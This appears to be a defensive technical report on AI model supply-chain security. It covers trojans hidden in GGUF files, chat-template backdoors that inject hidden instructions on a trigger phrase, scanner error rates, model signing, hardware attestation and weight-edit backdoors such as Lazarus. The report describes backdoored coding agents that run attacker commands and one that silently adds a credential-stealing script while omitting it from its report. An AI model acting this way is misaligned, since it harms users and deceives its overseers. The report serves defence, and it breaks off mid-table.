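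The account "Mir2k" offered two models as "uncensored", meaning they would refuse fewer requests. Both files had a Windows trojan stored after the last tensor. The software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so the models loaded and worked normally in chat. According to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the account uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November with the trojan already inside but nothing to start it. On 26 November it changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command. Running the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* points out that chatting with the model did not by itself infect anyone.

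Because of the delay, a company that inspected the template once and then kept downloading the latest version would have missed the attack. An engineer who read the template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong, although the extra data at the end of the file was there from the start. The attacker had also made that data harder to recognise. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other contained a compressed copy of the trojan without the usual marks of a Windows program.

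The other account, "timdedid", published three programming models that contained no trojan. When a user's message included a certain phrase, their templates inserted a false system instruction for any agent with terminal access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did. This method seems the more dangerous of the two for users of coding agents, because an agent that runs commands without asking could run the script without a person copying anything.

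The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the evidence doesn't support that number. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and one person may download a model several times. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November and never updated it received a trojan with no command to start it. The others were infected only if they ran the command. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

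Five in 226,310 is about one in 45,000, but that is one researcher's count on one day, and a scan detects only what it is designed to detect. *Canary*, an anonymous, undated audit of GGUF templates, counts 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. It searched for any template that secretly rewrites or suppresses the model's output, which may explain some of the difference. The two counts are probably also from different dates, so neither is a good estimate of how many malicious models exist. A scan of templates and file endings would also miss a backdoor in the weights.

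### How well template attacks work

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of altering a model's chat template. They added fewer than ten lines to each template to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. In one test, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They ran this test on 18 models from seven families, asking each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger.

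Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when both the altered template and the trigger were present. Under the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, one wrong answer was that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, rather than a priest. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal such a template unless the tester happened to use the trigger.

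When the tests were repeated on four programs for running models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the attack's success rate changed by less than 5% on average, though these tests covered only three of the 18 models. This small change is expected, since all four programs apply the template before the model receives any input.

The researchers tested agents in 3,868 trials, using three models and two standard sets of tasks. On one set, AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of trials with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. They dismiss Qwen's lower figure as a side effect of its long reasoning, because in most of the failed attacks it either ran out of space to reason or concentrated entirely on the user's task. That seems too quick, since a defender wants the model to concentrate on the user's task. Still, 19% is far too high for an agent with access to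 a cloud account.

Defences against prompt injection mostly did not help. They are meant for instructions that an agent finds in emails or web pages, but the template puts its instruction in the system message, which normally holds the operator's rules. On the other set of tasks, one defence reduced the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

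The researchers also altered the template of a model running OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The trigger was "make it production ready", a request any developer might make. In five trials with the trigger, the agent did the work but also added to the web page a script that sent visitors' credentials to the attacker. Its explanation of the changes did not mention the script. A careful code review might have caught the extra line, so the invented company should keep reviewing its agent's changes even when it believes the model is sound.

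These are all laboratory results, and two of the four authors work for the security company Pillar Security. But the timdedid templates use the same method, so the attack is no longer hypothetical.

### What scanners miss

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and a completed security scan of one raised no warning. The site's scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and flaws in model formats, while a malicious template is just text that uses ordinary template features. A scanner could look for templates that check the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction, but an attacker could disguise the phrase or split the logic across several places.

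Pillar Security (2025) reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025. Neither considered it a flaw in its platform, and both left users to vet models. That position is hard to defend because there are fairly few templates. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones across more than 1.8 million GGUF files. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, and the site would then have to check only new ones.

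Pickle scanners have a longer record, and researchers have published error rates for them. Qin and colleagues tested three established scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They calculated each scanner's error rates using only the files it managed to analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
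| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, appears to miss nothing, but its miss rate leaves out seven malicious files packed in ways it could not read. ModelScan wrongly cleared seven malicious files, and its miss rate implies that it analysed 83 of the 92, leaving nine unexamined. A company should therefore reject any file that its scanner cannot scan. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes an earlier case in which somebody deliberately damaged the pickle data in two malicious models. PickleScan reported an error at the damaged point but did not flag the dangerous instructions before it, which Python would already have carried out. The models apparently stayed on the site for more than eight months before Hugging Face removed them and improved the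 scanner.

False alarms matter as much in practice, because malicious files are rare. If ten files in 10,000 were malicious, at the rates above PickleScan would flag about 2,870 harmless files along with the ten, and DITTO about 70. Engineers who have to investigate thousands of false alarms will soon stop reading them. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. The label is sometimes right, as it was for Ali's adapter files.

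DITTO does better because it examines how a file uses a suspicious function, not only whether the function appears. It traces the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and a language model then judges the result. Relying on a language model is a weakness. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when the researchers replaced the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the model. DITTO still caught this attack when the researchers tried it, but they describe the test as preliminary. They also built the benchmark themselves, so an independent test might produce worse results.

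With a restricted loader, no one has to judge whether a file is malicious. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, has a weights-only mode that allows a pickle file to use only functions on an approved list, but some harmless models won't load. PickleBall, a research tool that works in a similar way, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. A company that needs only a handful of models is probably still better off using a restricted loader than investigating alarms, since it can usually choose another model or ask the publisher for a safetensors version.

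No comparable miss rate exists for templates in public repositories, because nobody knows how many malicious ones *Canary* missed. It reports no false alarms, by its own count.

### The order of checks

The cheap checks that do not load the model should come first. If a file fails one, the engineer should stop there.

1. Identify the format from the file's contents. The extension is unreliable: Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had extensions associated with pickle but no valid scan result, and found that 685 used pickle and 580 did not. The default should be to refuse pickle. If the company needs a model that exists only in that format, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine, since conversion usually means loading the file.
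2. Compare the size that the header implies with the actual size. For GGUF, the expected end of the file is the start of the weights plus the end of the farthest tensor, apart from any padding. Anything beyond that point needs an explanation.
3. Extract the chat template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the publisher's. Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make the website display a clean template while the file contains another, so reading the one on the website is not enough.
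4. Refuse loader code by default, and also read any instructions that ask the user to run a script. If a model really needs its own code, someone at the company should read it, save the approved copy and load only that copy.
5. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no internet connection, no real credentials and no agent tools. The engineer records any attempt to open a connection, start another program or read unrelated files, and erases the machine afterwards.

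The size check takes a single subtraction. If the weights in the invented company's GGUF file start 6,000,000 bytes into the file and the farthest tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,006,000,000 bytes long. If it is 4,017,470,000 bytes long, it is 11.47 MB too large, which is the size 黃 gives for the trojan in the Mir2k models. The difference is only 0.3% of the expected size, so it would be easy to miss without the calculation.

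Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, scans a GGUF file for hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model. It can also rebuild the file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. Deleting the file is usually wiser, because someone who hid a trojan in it may also have tampered with the weights.

Comparing templates is easier for the invented company than for most GGUF users. Publishers usually release full-precision weights, and other people compress them to GGUF and upload the result, so a user may have to trust a stranger's copy of the template. The invented company compressed the weights itself, so it can compare the template in its GGUF file with the one in the publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues object that many organisations change their templates for good reasons and a simple comparison would flag all of those changes. That is a serious problem for a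 site with millions of files, but a company with a few models can save its own approved version of each template and compare against that.

The absence of suspicious behavior on first load is only weak evidence that a file is safe. To avoid being observed, the malware in the fake Privacy Filter checked whether it was running in a virtual machine or a sandbox, and a template with a trigger phrase does nothing until someone types the phrase. Loading the file in isolation is still worthwhile because it limits the damage if the earlier checks missed something.

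After these checks, the invented company's engineers can fill in the scan-results row for the 4 GB file. A useful entry would be "GGUF; no data after the last tensor; template identical to the publisher's at the recorded revision; no outside code; first load on an isolated machine, with no attempted connections", followed by the date, the name and version of every scanner, and the file's digest. If they wrote only "Passed", a colleague couldn't tell from the entry what they had looked for. If anyone later changes the template, the digest will no longer match, and the engineers will have to repeat the checks. Signing the template and the weights together makes such a change harder to hide.

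## Signing weights and checking them up to the moment of use

A digest in the invented company's inventory exposes a changed file only if nobody has changed the inventory too. Signing the file makes tampering much harder to hide, because an attacker who can edit both the file and its recorded digest still needs the signer's key or account to produce a valid signature for the changed file.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

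The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature goes in a file of its own, so it works with any model format and nobody has to repackage the model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the steps in more detail:

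1. The signing program computes a digest of each file. A common choice is the SHA-256 function, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template get digests as well as the weights.
2. The program lists the file names and digests in a manifest. It uses a fixed order and layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
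3. It signs the manifest, then packs the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them, such as a certificate, into one small file.
4. The user's verification program confirms that the signature comes from the expected identity and fits the manifest. It then recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the list. If one differs, the whole check fails.

One signature over the whole list is safer than a signature for each file. If the publisher signed the files separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

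The signer's expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the download. An attacker who replaces the model can also write a new manifest and sign it with their own account, so that the signature, manifest and model all match. For signatures tied to an account, the user therefore tells the OMS tool which signer to expect and which login service confirms that signer's identity. The invented company can get both from the publisher's website and record them in its inventory next to the supplier's name.

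CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject models containing files that the manifest doesn't list. A company should do the same, because loading software may automatically pick up an extra configuration file or template. CoSAI also sees an advantage in separate digests, which let users check only the files they need. This is safe as long as the unchecked files never reach the server.

For the invented company's 16 GB download, step 4 takes 16 seconds at an assumed speed of 1 GB a second. If the disk and processor can keep up, handling the four weight files in parallel reduces this to about 4 seconds. The assumed speed is probably cautious. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second.

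Changing any one of the download's 128 billion bits makes the check fail. The manifest shows which file changed, so the engineers can download that 4 GB file again instead of all 16 GB. It can't show whether an attacker or a faulty disk caused the change.

### Lasting keys and short-lived certificates

Publishers traditionally sign with a private key, which they keep secret, often for years, and users check the signatures with the matching public key. This needs no outside service. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a study of how models reach the servers that run them, Kliukovkin (2026) points out that servers cut off from the internet need keys or certificates of this kind, because the newer method relies on public services.

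Long-lived keys have two weaknesses. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models until users stop accepting the key, and users need a reliable way to get the right public key. Josefsson (2026), in *Re: Best practices for signature verification*, a message to a security mailing list, says that PGP, a long-established signing system, still has the second problem. He suspects that PGP is blamed for it because PGP at least includes an attempt at a solution, while newer systems no longer do.

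Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived signing key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The developer or build system logs in and receives an identity token, which Sigstore's certificate authority accepts in exchange for a certificate. The certificate ties the signature to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, which keeps evidence of when the model was signed, so users can still verify it after the certificate expires.

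Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because the public log prevents an attacker from showing different records to different users. The log doesn't guarantee that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google concludes that it does. It may contain several signed versions, so someone who controls the download server can still give one user an old version and everyone else the new one.

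Sigstore also overstates what the log does when it says that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The log makes such a release visible, but only someone watching the log will notice it. A company that signs this way should set up an alert for any log entry under its identity that doesn't match a planned release. Some people also object that Sigstore depends on one central log. Josefsson agrees that it does but doesn't consider this a major problem, because the system relies on outside monitors and witnesses.

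For a publisher with thousands of users it has never met, Sigstore seems the better choice, since users only need to know an account name. The case is weaker for the invented company's own models, which only its servers load. An engineer can install the public key on those servers once, and with a public log, outsiders could see whenever the company signed a new model. The company could keep the private key in a device that signs without releasing it, or run a private copy of Sigstore. OMS supports both options in the same signature format, so the company can switch between them later.

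### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025. It describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signing for the models it hosts, but the commitment covers NVIDIA's own models, so those from other publishers in the catalogue may be unsigned.

Google's model hub, Kaggle, is at an earlier stage. OpenSSF lists it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype, in which the upload process signs each model automatically. Signing at upload is convenient for publishers, but the signature can't be used to detect earlier changes to the model. In 2025, Sigstore named Hugging Face, where the invented company got its base model, only as a hub that could build in the signing library. The company's engineers should check the repository for a signature, but there may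 not be one.

Signature checking lags behind signing. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines. Kliukovkin reports that Red Hat has a Kubernetes add-on that verifies OMS signatures before a program starts, but only for programs an administrator has marked. KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, had no such check built in. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed one, which was still under review in July 2026. A company that wants to enforce signatures today will therefore probably have to set up the check itself.

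### Signing the company's own versions

A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that were signed. When the invented company fine-tunes the model, it produces new files with new digests, and the 4-bit copy has yet another digest. The publisher's signature covers neither the fine-tuned files nor the 4-bit copy, so the company has to sign both.

| Weights | Whose signature covers them | What links them to the previous set |
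|---|---|---|
| 16 GB download | The publisher's, if there is one | |
| 16 GB after fine-tuning | The company's | The training log |
| 4 GB after compression | The company's | A second engineer repeated the compression |

The last column matters because a signature on a compressed file doesn't show that the file came from the original weights, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Someone who compressed a backdoored model could sign the result just as easily.

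Repeating the compression to check the link is difficult. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression with confidence. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that the researchers looked for. In a trial on four repositories that disclosed more than most, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the information on the model cards alone. When they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

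One of the missing details was a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds between a multiplication and the addition or subtraction that follows. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds that to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Differences like this can change the scale that the compression tool chooses for a block of weights, which changes the bytes in the file.

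The invented company's second engineer got a matching file, but a colleague with a different kind of laptop might not. The company should record the compiler and processor type along with the tool's version. It could also use the setting that gave Liu and Tsai identical files on every platform they tested. That setting increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

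Accepting a file that almost matches would be a mistake. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, without the changes being distinguishable from ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test also failed to detect a change aimed at the part of the model that represents individual words.

### Signing only part of a release

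In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied releases in which the publisher signs the weights but not the text files around them. They altered two of those files, the wrapper (code that prepares the model's input and edits its output) and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. Each file held half of a hidden condition, so somebody who inspected only one would see little wrong. When both halves were present, the wrapper changed the model's answer. The changes in the tests were harmless, such as an added banner.

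Without any defence, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers from the five main models. When the signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and configuration file, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. Arif and colleagues attribute the cases where it did not appear to the way software displays, reads or filters the answers. The hidden condition worked every time, and a signature on the weights can't stop a wrapper it doesn't cover, so the drop is not evidence that partial signing gives partial protection.

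This attack would be awkward to carry out because the wrapper needs a secret key at run time, and someone who can only upload files has no obvious way to put that key on the victim's machine. But the key only hides the condition and stops others from using it. The chat template attacks of Fogel and colleagues need no key, and an unsigned template is open to the same kind of tampering.

When a publisher signs the complete release, any change to the wrapper or configuration makes verification fail. This protects users against somebody who alters another publisher's release, but not against a malicious publisher, who can sign the whole package.

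The invented company's manifest for its coding agent should include the agent's standing instructions, the serving software's settings and any loading scripts as well as the GGUF file, because they can all change what the agent does. If the company later adds an adapter, the manifest should include that too.

### A stolen signing identity

A thief who copies a long-lived signing key can sign any number of models, and the owner may never learn how many. Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account or build system can obtain a genuine certificate. For example, signatures tied to the GitHub accounts that the LiteLLM attacker controlled would presumably have passed any check.

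Short-lived certificates limit how long an attacker can keep signing, but not how long the signatures remain valid. If someone breaks into a company's account for an hour and signs a malicious model, that model could still pass verification a year later. The company can use the public log to find everything signed under its identity during that hour and add the unwanted digests to a blocklist. This works only if the verification software supports a blocklist and somebody keeps it up to date.

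CoSAI seems to be mistaken in citing the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak. The attackers inserted malicious code into the build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself. Better protection for the key, or a certificate that expired sooner, would have made no difference.

### A model that was bad before anyone signed it

A successful signature check confirms only that the model hasn't changed since its creators signed it. It doesn't detect poisoning or tampering that happened before signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this by describing a successful check as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended.

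CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Signing early shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but it doesn't protect the training itself. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and it attributes such attacks to the lack of authenticity checks. Signatures would have revealed the sabotage only if it happened after the models were signed.

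A genuine signature can also be on the wrong model. Kliukovkin describes an attacker who controls the storage and replaces the current model with an older signed version, or with a different model from the same publisher. The check passes because the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. CoSAI claims that signing completely removes the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is true only in a narrow sense, since the hub can't change the files but can still choose which signed files to deliver. To prevent this, the company's policy has to name the expected model and version as well as the signer. For a company with a few models, it is simplest to require the exact digest too.

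### Checking at load time

The file on the server may change after the company has verified it. CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after the download and again just before the model loads. OpenSSF also recommends a check whenever someone builds a new model from an existing one, as the example company did when it fine-tuned the download.

Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds on a cloud server, using files as large as typical models. In each case he compared a plain download with one that computed the digest as the data arrived and one that computed it afterwards.

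| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Digest computed during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Digest computed afterwards | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Computing the digest during the download adds almost no time, because the processor works faster than the disk and network can deliver data. Computing it afterwards adds 7% for the smaller file and 53% for the larger one. The server had 32 GB of RAM, so it could keep much of the smaller file in memory, but it had to read the larger file from the disk a second time. The figures don't include checking the signature, which Kliukovkin has not yet measured. That time shouldn't depend on the size of the model.

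The invented company's agent loads a 4 GB file that is already on the server, so the check can't run during a download. At 1 GB a second, the check adds 4 seconds to each start.

The check has to block the model both when it finds a mismatch and when it can't finish. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, and a program that only warns about a missing signature will then load whatever is there. Kliukovkin's design has a warning mode to help companies introduce the check, but he stresses that it provides no protection. In strict mode, an attacker who can damage the files can stop the model from starting. He accepts that drawback, which is surely the right choice for an agent with access to a cloud account.

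Some Kubernetes security tools approve a model by its name or address before the program starts. If the program then downloads the model itself, those tools never inspect the files, and the address may by then lead to different ones. Kliukovkin therefore puts the check in the component that downloads the model.

Even then, another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check and before the model is used. Giving the model server read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the other program may still be able to write to the storage. On Kubernetes, a crashed model server may also restart and reload the files without repeating a check that ran before it first started. The invented company can reduce the risk by keeping other programs out of the model folder and making the check part of every server start.

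### Hashing on the graphics processor

Large models usually run in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), while ordinary verification runs on the computer's main processor. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel warn that an attacker could alter the weights as they move to the GPU. Such an attacker would already have deep access to the machine, so a company of 40 engineers has more pressing risks to address. But a check on the GPU would cover the copy of the weights that the model uses.

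Gan and Ghodsi built a tool called Sentry that does this. A digest function normally works through a file from beginning to end, which wastes a GPU's ability to do thousands of things at once. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes a digest for every block in parallel. It then combines the digests in pairs and repeats this until one remains. The invented company's 16 GB download would require about 2 million blocks and 21 rounds of pairing.

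On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, Sentry computed SHA-256 digests between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as Sigstore's method did on the CPU. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, it was up to 52 times as fast. Gan and Ghodsi also report a 269-fold speedup for SHA-3, a different hash function. CPUs have dedicated circuits for SHA-256, which makes their speed on it harder to beat.

The largest model in these tests was 8.6 GB, about half the size of the invented company's download. For the 4 GB file, even a thirtyfold speedup would save less than 4 seconds per start, so speed alone is a poor reason for the company to adopt Sentry. Speed matters more to organisations that load very large models many times a day. Sentry's digest also differs from an ordinary digest of the same file, so the publisher would have to use Sentry's method to sign the model. The digest covers the weights in the GPU's memory but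 not the chat template, which needs a separate check. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machine running the check is secure.

### Hardware attestation

That assumption is a problem for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider, because the provider controls the machines. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust the provider. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the server, so that the provider's software can't read or alter it. The processor can also produce an attestation of what is running in the virtual machine.

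To use it, the company sends the server a random number. The processor computes a digest of the software that started the virtual machine, adds the random number, and signs both with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The company then checks the signature and confirms that the digest matches software it has approved. The random number shows that the attestation isn't a recording of an old one. If the approved software loads only models with the correct digest, the attestation also indirectly covers the model.

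The GPU has to be part of the protected environment, or the weights will leave it as soon as the model loads. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA supports this on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara based their design on an upcoming Intel feature that would connect protected virtual machines directly to GPUs, and in 2025 they still listed hardware attestation as future work. KServe has already added a related feature that decrypts models only inside a protected environment, which keeps the weights secret but doesn't check whether they are the right ones.

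The loss of speed appears to be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. The company would also need suitable hardware, and somebody would have to approve a new digest after every software update.

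The attacks are a more serious objection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. The researchers used these recordings to extract attestation keys from current Intel systems. On AMD systems, they recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. An attacker with an Intel attestation key can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection, and the researchers showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

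A remote attacker can't attach a device to a server, so attestation is still useful against someone who has broken into the provider's software. It is much weaker against people with access to the data centre, including the provider's own staff, even though confidential computing is supposed to guard against them too. The invented company's most likely attacker is a thief targeting its cloud account, so it should prioritise the signature check at load time.

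### Finding out which model an API runs

A customer who reaches a model only through a supplier's API has no files to check. Some suppliers could offer hardware attestation, but otherwise the customer has to infer from the answers which model is running. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the reply depends on its training data and the supplier's instructions.

A hosted model is easiest to check when its weights are open. Suppose the invented company pays for a hosted copy of its base model as a backup. It can run the original weights itself, put the same questions to both copies and compare the answers. Single answers will often differ because language models generate text partly at random, so the company has to collect many and test whether the two sets follow the same pattern.

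Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of this kind. They tried it on models altered in ways a supplier might choose, such as compression or further training. With an average of ten answers per question, the test detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights.

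A supplier may cause a mismatch without cheating, for example by compressing the weights to save money or using a different chat template. If the company tests once a week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should also expect two or three false alarms a year from a supplier that has changed nothing, so it should repeat the test before complaining.

A supplier who wants to deceive its customers can make detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on the text of the answers don't reliably detect subtle changes, such as compression, or suppliers who substitute another model for only some requests. If a supplier sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, on average only one in ten test answers will come from that model. A supplier might also recognise the test questions and answer those with the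 real model. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many APIs don't reveal them.

With a closed model, the customer has no original to compare against and can only check new answers against its own dated record of earlier ones. The invented company's inventory should therefore list the identity of any hosted model as "claimed", with the date and result of the latest comparison.

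## Testing whether the weights hide planted behaviour

Signatures can't reveal a backdoor planted before the model was signed. To look for one, the hypothetical company has to test the model's behaviour or examine its weights.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can do about as well as a clean one on any set of test tasks that doesn't contain the trigger, and adding more tasks without the trigger won't help reveal the backdoor.

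Trying triggers at random is hopeless because there are too many possibilities. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts text. A five-token trigger could therefore take more than 32,000⁵ forms, or about 3 × 10²², and trying them all at a million attempts a second would take about a billion years.

It is more useful to guess which trigger an attacker would choose. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives examples such as a repository named in a user's request, a production server named in a tool's output, or a date. An attacker targeting the invented company might well use the name of one of its repositories or servers, and its engineers know those names better than any outside tester. They could run the agent on an isolated machine with copies of the real repositories and the clock set to next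 year. This would still miss any trigger they didn't think of.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor that testers can't find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

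### Microsoft's Lazarus study

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished model by changing fewer than ten of its neurons. A neuron is a small unit that responds to certain patterns in the text and makes the model more likely to write certain words. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's answers. The attack, called Lazarus, rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they stay mostly inactive until the trigger appears, then make the model write a command. It needs roughly one neuron per token of the command. Even a short command can do serious damage, because it can download and run a longer program with all the agent's access.

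The researchers tested the attack on three open-weight models. The table shows how often it succeeded on two of them when the trigger appeared while the agent was working. An attacker needs example sessions to adjust the neurons, and the number of examples mattered much more for one model than for the other.

| Model | Neurons changed | Success with 23 examples | Success with about 2,400 examples |
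|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 51.0% | 83.7% |

For the third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, the success rate was 98.7% with one type of trigger and 100% with the other. These figures may be too high, because the researchers measured them on the same data they used to choose the attack's settings.

Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, where the researchers checked whether the model could predict each token of the command when given the correct tokens before it. That is easier than writing the whole command unaided. When Nemotron wrote freely, it still produced the command about 99% of the time when the trigger was present. For one of the two triggers, it also produced the command in about 3 of 2,169 sessions (0.14%) where the trigger was absent, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the command never appeared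 without the trigger holds only for the recorded sessions. A company that logs its agent's commands might discover a backdoor when the command appears without its trigger.

The attack is harder if the attacker doesn't know which agent software the victim uses, because each program expects commands in its own format. To cover many formats at once, the researchers changed 60 neurons in Qwen. The attack succeeded 75% and 26% of the time on two formats included in the examples, and 40% of the time on one that was not. In most of the failures on the 26% format, the model got the command right but made a mistake in the surrounding formatting.

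Ordinary tests showed little sign of a backdoor. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each backdoored version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Average scores on competition mathematics fell by at most about four percentage points.

The attacker must be able to change the weights before the victim deploys the model, but does not need to control the agent's software, its instructions or the machine it runs on. The attack also takes far less computing power than training. An insider could do it, or someone who uploads altered copies of popular models to a public site. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that an outsider could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. At the invented company,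 anyone who can write to the model folder has enough access.

Microsoft had not seen any attacker use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security. Zeng and colleagues say that an AI coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, found the central idea for it autonomously in February 2026. Attackers can use similar tools, so they may soon start using the technique.

Researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing their weights directly in 2020 and 2022. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited a language model to state a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard tests. BadEdit, a later method, plants backdoors using techniques adapted from those for editing a model's factual knowledge. Zeng and colleagues argue that such methods lose exact control over the planted text as it gets longer. This matters for an attack on an agent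 because one wrong character can stop a command from running.

### How well auditors find the edited neurons

Microsoft recommends using advanced AI agents to inspect weights for edits like these. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security vendor Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's blog post gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. His objection to the post is fair, but the paper does give error rates.

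Zeng and colleagues had two AI models audit 114 edited and 103 unedited models. The auditors could examine each model's weights and run it, but they had no original to compare it with. Each audit could take up to two hours.

| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
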